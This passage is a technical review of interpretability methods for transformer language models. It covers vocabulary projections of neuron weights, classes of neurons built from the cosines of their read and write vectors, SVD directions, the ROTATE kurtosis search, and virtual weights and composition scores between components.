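Their only comparison with running text used 60 film reviews. For each position and layer, they took the most active neurons and counted how many of the stream's top 100 tokens appeared in those neurons' lists. The lists contained more of these tokens than of the top 100 for a stream vector from a random position. This is fairly weak evidence for the read vectors, because a neuron is active when r · h is large, and that alone should produce some overlap between the lists of r and h.

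Dar and colleagues found a more surprising result when they fine-tuned the top three layers of the small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They projected the change in each weight vector, and the resulting lists often contained words such as *amazing*, *masterpiece* and *incompetence*. This pattern appeared in the neurons' read vectors and the attention heads' query, key and value weights, all of which read from the stream, but not in the two kinds of weights that write to it. The paper offers no explanation. Perhaps a classifier still has to detect words of praise and blame but no longer has to predict any words.

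### Comparing and combining different models

Projecting the weights of two models with the same vocabulary gives lists over the same tokens, even if the models' streams have different dimensions. Dar and colleagues used this to compare copies of BERT, an older language model, that differ only in their random starting point. They projected the weights of two copies, correlated the vectors in each layer of one with those in each layer of the other, and found the best one-to-one matching of layers. Most layers matched the layer with the same number in the other copy. Without the projection, the matching looked random. This is their strongest result because no person had to judge whether a list made sense.

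They also tried to transfer a skill between models by "stitching" them together without further training. They multiplied the stream from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium by that model's token matrix and then by the pseudo-inverse of the small GPT-2's token matrix, and fed the result to the three layers they had fine-tuned on film reviews. In 3 of 11 runs, the combined model classified about 70% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but only when the stream came from the top layers of the larger model. The other eight runs did not clearly beat chance.

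The stitching result suggests that the vocabulary can serve as a shared space near the output but is unreliable elsewhere. None of these experiments directly tests whether the top tokens of W r are the ones that activate a given neuron.

### Tied and separate matrices

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but in models with separate matrices, r can be multiplied by either one. W_E r shows which input tokens the neuron responds to, and W_U r shows which predictions it responds to. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's embedding and unembedding vectors in several such models and found them largely perpendicular, so the two lists of tokens can be very different.

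Gerstner and Schütze give examples from OLMo-7B. Neuron 6517 in layer 4 activates on *Ireland*. When they projected its weights with W_E, *Ireland* was among the top tokens for both read vectors and for the write vector. With W_U, the gate vector's top tokens were still clearly about Ireland, but those of the other two vectors were harder to interpret. Another neuron in layer 4 activates on *Vietnam*, and the word appeared when they projected its write vector, with the sign reversed, using W_E. Early neurons may therefore both read and write in the input encoding, in which case the usual projection of w through W_U is wrong for them. They picked these neurons unsystematically, so the examples don't show how common this is.

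Avrahamy and colleagues projected both read and write vectors through W_U, and they chose layers with this problem in mind. They studied layers 4 and 18 in Gemma 2, which ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't tie them, so they limited their main tests to layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream is closer to the output encoding.

A tied model has only one list, which can't separate inputs from predictions. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the early layers of such a model also have to work with input vectors that training shaped mainly for prediction.

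### The effective embedding

Some researchers therefore replace W_E with the first MLP's output when given W_E as input. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call this the effective embedding. Computing it means feeding each token's embedding through the first MLP without adding any attention output, so the result depends only on that token. Multiplying these vectors by r gives a new score for each token.

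We should expect the first MLP to change the embedding in a tied model. Without any layers, the score for *Obama* after *Barack* would be the dot product of their vectors, which is also the score for *Barack* after *Obama*. Language isn't symmetrical, so the model has to move the input token's vector away from its embedding to predict well.

McDougall and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 small still uses the original embedding after this step by subtracting the current token's embedding from the stream just after the first MLP. Over 3,000 documents, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. On average, the later layers don't need the original embedding, so comparing their read vectors with W_E could be misleading.

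They used the effective embedding to study an attention head in layer 10 that lowers the logits of words it attends to. They calculated from the weights alone that attending to a token would put that token among the 10 most suppressed for 84.7% of the vocabulary. In real text, this happened 78.2% of the time when the head attended strongly to a token. A reading that starts from individual tokens can evidently predict behaviour well even in a late layer, at least for a head with such a simple function.

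The effective embedding also helped separate inputs from predictions. In the head's input, McDougall and colleagues represented a predicted token by its row of W_U and the tokens in the text by their effective embeddings. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most to the token that matched the prediction. The match was much weaker when they used effective embeddings for both. So the head attends to words that the model is about to repeat, which the tied matrix alone could not have shown.

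The effective embedding is still an approximation. On texts where this head was most useful, keeping only the part of its input that lies along the effective embedding at the most attended tokens lowered attention to those tokens by a median of 0.09, compared with an average attention of only 0.21. Running each token through all the layers below the head, with attention only to itself and the start of the text, reduced the median drop to 0.06. The rest of what the head reads seems to depend on context.

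Including the first MLP doesn't always help. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied it to the embeddings of every model they studied except Llama 3.1 70B, which gave better results without it. They used it for Pythia, which keeps W_E and W_U separate, so tying can't be the only reason it helps.

### The sign of a gated neuron

A gated neuron's activation can be negative, so its output projection is ambiguous without its read vectors. When r_gate · x̂ is well above zero, the neuron promotes the tokens at the top of the list W_U w if r_in · x̂ is positive, and those at the bottom if it is negative. When r_gate · x̂ is slightly negative, this is reversed, but the effect is weaker because Swish never goes below about −0.28.

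The method for plain neurons would misclassify neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B as a suppression neuron, because *when* is at the bottom of its output list. Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on 20 million tokens of its training text and found that the neuron's activation ranged from −6.1 to 2.7. Its strongest activations are therefore negative, so they subtract w and promote *when*.

One can try to guess the usual sign of a neuron's activation from the cosine between r_gate and r_in. If the two vectors point in similar directions, an input that opens the gate will probably also make r_in · x̂ positive. The guess is right for the *when* neuron, whose cosine is −0.45. Gerstner and Schütze use this rule to separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons, but they warn that it is not very trustworthy. The cosine is close to zero for most neurons, and a value far from zero can still mislead.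 Neuron 9634 in layer 31 has a cosine of −0.72, yet its largest positive activation is 5.1 and its largest negative one is only −3.5.

Avrahamy and colleagues avoid guessing by giving each gated neuron two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

### Comparing read and write vectors

We can compare what a neuron reads with what it writes without using the vocabulary. Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosines between r_in and w, r_gate and w, and r_gate and r_in for every neuron in 12 models. This took less than a minute per model.

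Flipping the signs of r_in and w together doesn't change what the neuron does, but it reverses the sign of the cosine between r_gate and w. That sign is therefore arbitrary, and only the cosine's size matters. The cosine between r_in and w keeps its sign. They defined six classes, using 0.5 as the cutoff for a cosine that clearly differs from zero. The last column gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, calculated from their counts.

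| Class | Cosine of r_in and w | Size of the cosine of r_gate and w | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

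In the pure case, all three vectors of an enrichment neuron lie along one line. If the stream points toward a prediction of *review*, the neuron adds more of that direction. A depletion neuron detects the *review* direction and subtracts it. The conditional versions do this only when a separate condition opens the gate, such as when the model is predicting a verb. Their r_in · x̂ can be positive or negative, and in either case a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the component already in the stream, while a conditional depletion neuron weakens it.

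A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, by an amount that depends on the stream's dot product with r_in. In the *when* neuron, for example, the gate opens when the stream points away from *when*, and the neuron promotes *when* to the extent that words about time are present. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unlike either of its read vectors.

The third cosine, between r_gate and r_in, only determines whether a neuron is labeled "atypical". For example, if r_gate and r_in are perpendicular and w lies halfway between them, w has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The neuron then counts as "atypical" enrichment, because in the pure case the two read vectors would be parallel. The shares in the table include the atypical neurons.

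Two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so neurons that meet the 0.5 cutoff clearly don't have related weights by accident. But at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of w's squared length lies along the read direction. Gerstner and Schütze almost never found the pure cases. They think most enrichment neurons add related information instead of repeating what they read, for example by adding *Dublin* when they detect *Ireland*.

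### From enrichment to depletion

The mix of classes depends strongly on depth. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction that they read, and this share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The last few layers have fewer neurons that write along a direction they read, and those are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some other models also have many conditional depletion neurons from the middle layers onward.

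In all 12 models, the median cosine between r_in and w is positive in the early-middle layers and falls below zero by the end. Because this median is taken over all neurons, it doesn't depend on the cutoff. Many neurons in the orthogonal class still lean slightly toward enrichment or depletion.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early-middle layers collect facts associated with the words in the text, and that late layers remove whatever isn't useful for predicting the next token. This fits other work on how models recall facts, but so far the weights establish only the neurons' geometry, not their function. Gerstner and Schütze left the causal test to future work, which would remove the neurons of one class and see what the model loses.

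Their case studies show that a neuron doesn't always do what its class implies. They chose one late neuron with a clear output list from each class in OLMo-7B. The conditional enrichment neuron promotes *well* and, as expected, responds most strongly after *Oh*. The depletion neuron, number 9634 in layer 31, has weights that mark it as one that removes *again*. But after *once*, where *again* is a plausible next word, r_gate · x̂ is slightly negative and r_in · x̂ is positive, and the resulting small negative activation makes *again* more likely.

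The cosine between r_gate and r_in is near zero for most neurons, but the two vectors can still detect a single concept, because perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and found it in several of their case studies. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If both read vectors were (1, 0), half of all inputs would open the gate and make the activation strongly positive. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), only the quarter with both entries positive would do so, which can make detection more precise.

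### Neurons that write against their trigger

In older models without gates, writing against the input seems more common in the early layers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. OPT uses plain ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, so the sign problem doesn't arise.

They looked for neurons that act as detectors for particular tokens, using activations on more than 5 million tokens of text. A neuron had to meet three conditions:

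- between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations;
- a token counts as detected only if the neuron is active at least 95% of the times that token occurs;
- the detected tokens together still account for at least 95% of the activations.

The largest model has 5,351 such neurons in its lower half. Most respond to variants of one word, such as *weather* with and without a capital letter. Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not, and together they cover more than 10,000 tokens.

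Voita and colleagues then projected the neurons' write vectors onto the vocabulary and looked at both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens. The top tokens were plausible next words, such as *patterns* and *conditions* for the *weather* neuron, and *weather* itself was at the bottom. More than 80% of the token detectors had write vectors that pointed away from the tokens that activate them, though those tokens did not always have the very lowest scores. Reading only the top of these lists, as in the earlier work on promoted concepts, would miss this.

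Voita and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a mechanism for removing the current token from the stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so the current token's encoding eventually interferes with the prediction. The neurons could also be stopping the model from repeating the word, since a negative score lowers that word's logit. The projection can't distinguish between the two explanations. Voita and colleagues measured what activates these neurons, but they inferred the removal from the weights and didn't check how much of the token's encoding disappears from the stream.

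The same study found neurons that activate only at certain positions in the text, regardless of the words. W_E r can't identify these, but if the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, one could compare r with those vectors instead. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never activated across over 20 million tokens of varied text. Their weights still produce ranked lists of tokens, so a reader who has only the lists could easily describe functions that these neurons never perform.

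## Separating the concepts mixed in one neuron

Vocabulary projections are easiest to read when a neuron represents a single concept, but many neurons don't. Suppose a write vector is the sum of two directions, one that promotes words about drinks and one that promotes words about tax. If the two are equally long, the neuron's top tokens mix *coffee* and *soda* with *audit* and *levy*. If the drinks direction is three times as long, drink words fill the top of the list and tax words appear much further down, where few people look. The second case is more misleading because the top tokens give no sign that the neuron also promotes tax words.

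### Directions from the whole layer

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the company Conjecture, argued that individual neurons are the wrong unit to read. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, they projected the main directions of whole weight matrices onto the vocabulary instead. Let W_out be the matrix whose columns are the write vectors of all the neurons in a layer. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as

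W_out = σ₁ p₁ q₁ᵀ + σ₂ p₂ q₂ᵀ + …

Each p is a direction in the residual stream, and each q has one entry per neuron. They all have length 1, the p's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the q's. The numbers σ, called singular values, run from largest to smallest. If the neurons' activations form the vector a, the layer adds

σ₁ (q₁ · a) p₁ + σ₂ (q₂ · a) p₂ + …

to the stream, so p₁ is the direction in which the layer can write most for a given overall amount of activation. Millidge and Black sorted the tokens by W_U p for each of the top directions. They did the same for the layer's read vectors and for the value-output matrices of attention heads.

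In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, most of these lists had a clear theme, while lists from random matrices had none. The list for the top direction was usually an exception, with only very common or very rare tokens. SVD doesn't determine the sign of p, so both ends of a list can be meaningful. Sometimes the two ends had opposite themes, such as fire and ice.

Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from each layer's read vectors, and counted a direction as readable only if about 70% to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme. The share of readable directions rose steadily with depth. They also had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 found a theme in roughly 40% to 50% of directions in the early layers and 80% to 90% in the late ones. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists,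 and using a second prompt to check its answers only partly corrected this.

*Traveling Words* (2023) applied SVD to attention heads and found an even sharper change with depth. It reports no readable heads in layer 0 and one in layer 5, but most heads in layer 11 were readable.

One way to test whether a direction matters is to delete it by subtracting its term σ p qᵀ from the matrix. Millidge and Black deleted a direction for fire from a head in layer 22. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word *fire*, this lowered the probability of *fire* far more than deleting the head's other directions did, while deleting the direction for ice raised it. But removing one direction from one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. They tested only a few directions this way, so the evidence for the rest is how their token lists look.

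A direction can be large and readable without helping the model do a task. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) learned a mask over singular directions to pick out those that matter for a task. One direction in a layer-11 head had a large singular value and a clearly feminine token list, yet its mask value was close to zero when the task was to choose between pronouns. Its activation was almost the same on male and female examples, so it didn't help the model tell them apart.

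Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, addressed the lack of causal evidence more systematically. They split the MLPs of GPT-2 models into pairs of directions, one that detects and one that writes, and measured each pair's direct contribution to the predictions. They report that this method is orders of magnitude faster than training a sparse autoencoder, the usual network for dictionary learning.

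SVD has some limits that better testing can't remove. It returns perpendicular directions, at most one for each dimension of the stream, whereas in superposition the stream holds more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix their directions, so neither direction has a stable meaning. One can't safely ignore the small singular values either. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared trained matrices with what chance would produce and found signs of learning among the smallest values as well as the largest.

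SVD orders directions by size and doesn't favour those with a single meaning. All neurons in the layer also share the same directions p. Each neuron's write vector is a weighted sum of them, so a readable p doesn't show which concepts a particular neuron mixes.

### Kurtosis as a search target

ROTATE, which Avrahamy and colleagues published in April 2026, works on one neuron at a time. It searches near the neuron's weight vector for directions whose projections have high kurtosis.

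Kurtosis is useful here because it falls as a neuron mixes more concepts. The prediction neuron that raised 10 tokens out of 1,000 had a kurtosis of about 98. If it also promoted a second group of 10 tokens, its kurtosis would fall to 48, and with ten groups it would be only 8. Real neurons fit this pattern, since those already linked to single concepts have unusually high kurtosis.

However, kurtosis measures only how few tokens stand out, so ten unrelated tokens would also give 98. Avrahamy and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their search kept settling on "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths. They had to exclude a list of known glitch tokens.

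ROTATE treats a neuron's write vector and its two read vectors separately, but in the same way. Let w be any of the three. The search starts from a random vector h and reflects w in the plane perpendicular to h, which is called a Householder reflection:

v = w − 2 (h · w / h · h) h

For example, if w = (2, 1) and h = (1, −1), then h · w = 1 and h · h = 2, so v = (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2). The reflection changes the direction of w but not its length. With h = w − v, one reflection can turn w into any vector v of the same length, so a search over h covers every possible direction. The method doesn't need a true rotation, despite its name. Avrahamy and colleagues tried one, made of two reflections, and it performed no better.

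The search then adjusts h for up to 3,000 steps to minimize a loss with two terms:

loss = −λ log(1 + γ) + 1 − cos(v, w)

Here γ is the kurtosis of W_U v minus 3, so a normal distribution has γ = 0. The first term rewards a peaked projection, and 1 − cos(v, w) penalizes moving away from the original vector. Without the penalty, the search could drift to peaked directions that have nothing to do with the neuron. The constant λ balances the two terms, and 0.3 worked best. At that value, doubling a large γ offsets a drop of about 0.2 in the cosine.

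The resulting v is a "vocabulary channel". To find the next one, ROTATE masks the tokens that stood out by setting their scores to zero, then starts again from w with a new random h. In the best setting, a token stood out if its score was more than four standard deviations from the mean. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each vector.

Without the masking, almost every search in 20 rounds found the same direction again. Subtracting each channel from w, the more usual way to avoid repeats, worked less well than masking. With masking, the channels are fairly stable. Across four runs from different random starts on 50 gate vectors, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

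On one high-end GPU, processing a layer takes 3.8 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 6.7 hours for Llama 3.1 8B, so all 32 layers of Llama would take about 214 hours.

### How much the channels could owe to the method

A readable list of tokens is weak evidence that a channel belongs to the neuron, because the loss lets the search move far from w. With λ = 0.3, the search can move to a direction with a cosine of only 0.5 to w whenever this makes 1 + γ more than about five times as large. Peaked directions exist in the stream whatever w is, so ROTATE would probably return readable lists for a random vector too.

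Reconstructing w is not a strong test of the channels either. Avrahamy and colleagues report that 50 channels together account for nearly all of w's length, but the loss pulls every channel toward w. If each channel is partly w and partly something else, combining 50 of them cancels much of the other part and recovers w, even if no individual channel is meaningful.

They checked whether channels merely reorder the top tokens in the neuron's raw projection, W_U w. For 20 gate vectors from Gemma, they looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens rank in that projection. About 97% were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000.

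This rules out simple reordering, but random tokens would also give a median about this close to the middle of the list. A token's raw score is the dot product of its row with the whole vector w, and splitting w into channels doesn't change that score. So a stream that pointed only toward a typical channel token would not open the gate more than one that pointed toward a random token. The stream in a real text contains much more than one token's direction, so the channels could still be useful, but only tests on behaviour can show whether they are.

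### Testing what activates the neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel in words. To test whether a description was faithful, they used another prompt to have a language model write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that shouldn't. The description passed if the neuron's peak activations were significantly higher on the first set.

In the layers chosen for the main tests, 46% to 71% of ROTATE's descriptions passed, compared with 33% to 49% for the existing sparse autoencoder features whose directions best matched the neuron. Random descriptions passed 20% to 25% of the time. ROTATE's rate was lowest in Gemma, at 46%, so a real channel's description there was only about twice as likely to pass as a random one.

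Completeness measures how much of the neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For each gate vector, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 of the 1,000 texts that activated the neuron most. They assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product with the stream at that point. They then gave a language model the text and five descriptions, one for the assigned channel and four for channels of other neurons, and had it choose the one that best explained the activation. It picked the assigned channel's description 49% to 60% of the time with ROTATE and 36% to 49% with the sparse autoencoder features, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

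ROTATE may have had an advantage here, because it produces up to 50 channels per vector, while the baseline used the 15 best-matching features. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to fit a given text.

ROTATE finds its channels without running the model on any text, but the descriptions of those channels rely on text. The language model that wrote them was given each channel's top 50 tokens and up to five passages in which the channel was strongly active. Both tests therefore measure the channel together with these examples, and don't show how well someone could do with the weights alone.

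Simpler methods did much worse. Treating successive batches of 50 tokens from the raw list as channels scored 10% for faithfulness and 4% for completeness on 20 Gemma neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried independent component analysis, a standard technique for separating mixed signals, on the token vectors most and least similar to w. Like ROTATE, it looks for peaked distributions, but it scored 25% and 18%, about the same as chance. Both alternatives used the same description-writing model as ROTATE, so ROTATE's results evidently depend on more than that model.

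### Removing channels

A causal test removes one channel from the neuron and checks whether only the matching behaviour disappears. To remove v from a vector w, one subtracts the part of w that lies along it:

w_ablated = w − (w · v / v · v) v

On the input side, removing the channel assigned to a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different channel barely changed it. This is good evidence that different texts activate the neuron through different parts of its weights, though the way channels are assigned contributes to the result. Removing a channel v from the input weights w lowers their dot product with the stream x by (w · v / v · v)(v · x), and the assigned channel is by definition the one with the largest v · x.

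The output side needs a different test, because an active neuron writes its whole write vector, which promotes all its output channels at once. Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into the model in place of a token's embedding and has the model generate text that describes the vector's content. The prompt contained examples of words repeated after an arrow, followed by the write vector. They counted how many of the generated tokens were among the channel's top 50 tokens.

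Removing a channel reduced the share of its own tokens by 87% to 90% on average (from about 18% to 2% for one Gemma neuron). Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised the share by 14% to 24% on average, but the standard deviations were 55 to 60 percentage points. Individual channels therefore often changed a lot when an unrelated one was removed, so the separation is less clean than the averages suggest.

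Patchscopes inserts the write vector w, greatly enlarged, at the bottom of the model, whereas the neuron writes it in layer 18. Gemma uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output, so a vector that resembles the output row for *until* also resembles the input embedding of *until*. A prompt about repeating words should therefore make the model produce *until*, and removing the resemblance should prevent that. The result shows that the channels separate the vocabulary content of w, but not how each channel affects predictions when the neuron is active in ordinary text.

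Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma best illustrates what ROTATE adds. Its activation is positive on code with comparison operators and on formal text about plus and minus signs, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The gate vector has one channel for *negative* and another for *until*, so both kinds of text can open the gate. The vector r_in has related channels, and its dot product with the residual stream is positive for the mathematical text and negative for *until*. The neuron promotes *positive*, *negative*, dashes and closing brackets when its activation is positive, and *wasn't*, *until* and *wait* when it is negative. A single token list for each vector could easily have missed one of these two functions.

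### Describing whole neurons

To describe a whole neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model summarize its first 25 gate channels and first 25 r_in channels in up to 50 words, separately for positive and negative activations. For 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama, they compared these summaries with two other sets of descriptions. They made the first set from each neuron's 20 most activating texts and the top tokens of its raw projections. The second set came from Choi and colleagues (2024), who generated many candidate descriptions from activating texts and scored them by how well they predicted activations.

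A language model was given a text that activated the neuron and chose the better of two descriptions. A choice counted as a win only if the model made it again with the descriptions in reverse order. ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with Choi and colleagues' on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. On the top 100 texts from the corpus used to write the descriptions, ROTATE roughly tied with the simpler baseline. Avrahamy and colleagues explain that methods based on activating texts describe a neuron well at its highest activations but miss what it does at moderate ones, while the weights cover both.

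This is plausible, but the contest also favoured broad descriptions. Under the judge's instructions, a description should win if at least one of its themes fits the text, with no penalty for themes that don't. ROTATE's summaries often list many themes. For neuron 6946 in layer 22, both competing descriptions were mainly about sleep, and the text was C++ code for finding a host name. ROTATE won, perhaps because its description also mentioned code that filters arrays.

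For neuron 2241 in layer 18, which responded to "prose *poem*", ROTATE's summary listed code, numerical identifiers, word fragments and coupons, and it lost to a short description about poetic forms. Three graduate students repeated 50 of the comparisons. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, but the students followed the same instructions as the model. The win rates show that ROTATE's summaries cover more of what activates a neuron, but they don't show that a reader can use the summaries to predict when it will be active.

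### Other layers and other kinds of function

Avrahamy and colleagues picked their main layers for how well they align with the vocabulary. They also tested several others, with these results in percent:

| Model and test | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness | 46.9 | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 | – | 42.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, completeness | 40.7 | 55.7 | 43.5 | 59.7 | – | 37.4 |
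| Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | – | 49.7 | 49.3 | 70.9 | 57.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, completeness | – | 41.3 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 49.3 | – |

ROTATE beat chance in every layer, but in both models its completeness was highest in the two layers used for the main tests. In the other layers it was 36% to 44%, no better than that of sparse autoencoder features in the main layers. Those features might also do worse in the other layers, so ROTATE could still outperform them there. But the headline figures describe ROTATE under favourable conditions.

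Faithfulness hardly varies with depth in Gemma. In Llama's early layers it is still about 50%, even though Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices and early layers tend to align poorly with W_U. This could be partly because the descriptions also draw on activating texts. If a channel's token list is uninformative but its five example passages are all about football, a language model can still write a description that passes.

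Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that ROTATE also can't find functions that aren't expressed in the vocabulary, such as tracking position or regulating confidence. For an entropy neuron, a search for peaked projections leads away from the part of the write vector that regulates confidence.

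## Virtual weights: how strongly one component feeds another

Vocabulary projections describe the directions a neuron reads and writes only to the extent that those directions resemble tokens. Virtual weights compare what one component writes with what a later one reads, without using the vocabulary.

### From the sum to a product

Suppose a neuron in layer 5 has activation a and write vector w, and a neuron in layer 9 has read vector r. Because the stream is a sum, the first neuron's share of the second one's input is

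a (r · w) / s(x)

The factor r · w is the virtual weight. If the first neuron writes w = (2, 1) and the second reads along r = (1, −1), the virtual weight is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. With an activation of 3 and a stream size s(x) of 1.5, the first neuron raises the second one's input by 3 × 1 / 1.5 = 2. A neuron that writes (0, 2) has a virtual weight of −2 with the same reader, so it lowers the reader's input when active.

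A gated neuron has two virtual weights, r_gate · w and r_in · w, with each earlier neuron. The first shows whether the earlier neuron tends to open the gate, and the second which way it pushes the linear factor. If the earlier neuron is also gated, its activation can be negative, which reverses both effects.

Elhage and colleagues define virtual weights for whole layers. If the rows of a matrix R are the read vectors of a later layer and the columns of W are the write vectors of an earlier one, the product RW contains every virtual weight between the two layers. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so RW has about 9.4 million entries. The 12 layers form 66 pairs of earlier and later layers, so the model has about 623 million virtual weights between neurons.

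Attention heads need matrices even when there are only two components. When a head attends from position i to an earlier position j, it adds

A_ij W_OV x_j

to the stream at position i (leaving out normalization). A_ij is the share of its attention that goes to j. W_OV is the head's value-output matrix, transposed from the earlier W_VO because vectors here are columns. What a head writes depends on what it reads, so the connection from a head to a neuron is a row of numbers, rᵀ W_OV, with one entry for each dimension of the stream.

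Connections into a head are more complicated because a head uses the stream to form queries, keys and values. Its attention from position i to position j depends on the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x_i provides the query and x_j the key. It then copies a value from x_j. An earlier head can affect any of the three, and Elhage and colleagues call these cases query, key and value composition.

| Where the earlier head's output enters | Product | What it changes |
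|---|---|---|
| Query | W_QKᵀ W_OV | Where the later head attends from this position |
| Key | W_QK W_OV | How much attention this position receives |
| Value | W_OV (later head) × W_OV (earlier head) | What the later head copies from this position |

If the earlier component is a neuron, w replaces the earlier head's W_OV. A well-known case of key composition is the induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. At every position, an earlier head writes information about the previous token. The induction head's keys read this information, so when the current token is *Barack*, the head attends to the token that followed the previous *Barack*.

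### What the product leaves out

A virtual weight does not depend on how active the earlier neuron is. A weight of 1 with a typical activation of 0.1 matters less than a weight of 0.2 with a typical activation of 10. Virtual weights between heads likewise leave out the attention pattern, which the model computes anew for every text.

The scale s(x) is also missing. It doesn't change which earlier component contributes most at a given position, but each step in a chain of connections has its own unknown factor, so the uncertainty multiplies.

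Virtual weights also cover only the direct connection, and layers in between may cancel or re-encode what the earlier component wrote.

A virtual weight describes only two components at a time, so it also omits interactions between inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1.5 and two earlier neurons each add 1 to its input. Either one alone leaves the neuron inactive, but together they bring its activation to 0.5. Neither virtual weight shows that the neuron needs both. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that the joint effect of two small changes to a component's input can differ from the sum of their separate effects, by an amount that depends on both changes and on the later computation. One therefore can't always divide a behaviour into independent scores for each connection.

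### The composition score and its chance level

Raw virtual weights are hard to compare, because they grow with the lengths of the vectors. In a gated neuron, one can double r_in and halve w without changing what the neuron does, although this halves all its virtual weights with later neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore divided by the sizes of the two matrices when they compared attention heads:

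C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||)

Here ||R|| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R. The composition score C lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, it is the absolute value of the cosine between r and w, so it is the same whether the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one.

For matrices, C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the directions the later component reads and the directions the earlier one writes. Each pair of directions is weighted by the shares of squared strength that the two components give them. If a head gives 90% of its squared reading strength to one direction and 10% to a perpendicular one, and an earlier neuron writes exactly along the second, then C² is 0.1.

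Interpreting a score requires knowing what random weights would produce. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that if one component's directions are random relative to the other's, C² averages exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. For two neurons, this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random vector favours none of the axes, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. For matrices, C² is a weighted average of such terms, so it has the same mean.

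GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the cosine between two random vectors there has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.2 is about 5.5 standard deviations from zero, even though only 4% of the write vector's squared length lies along the read vector. About one random pair in 45 million would have a cosine at least that far from zero in either direction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations from zero.

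### Neuron pairs in GPT-2

Wang computed these scores for all connections between the neurons, attention heads and token matrices of seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. On one consumer graphics card, this took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The table gives the results for pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small.

| Size of the cosine | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
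|---|---|---|
| At least 0.15 | About 18,000 | 511,605 |
| At least 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| At least 0.30 | Practically none | 26,100 |
| At least 0.50 | Practically none | 2,066 |

The largest cosine is 0.89. Training has clearly aligned many neurons with one another, but the 140,927 pairs make up only about one pair in 4,400. The rest of the distribution is almost exactly what chance predicts, with a spread within 3% of the theoretical value.

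Chance-level connections can still matter when added together. If 1,000 earlier neurons each wrote a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the sum of their contributions along a unit read vector would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is more than the best-aligned pair in the model would contribute at the same length. An earlier neuron with a large virtual weight may be an important input, but the later neuron's activation may depend more on many inputs with small weights.

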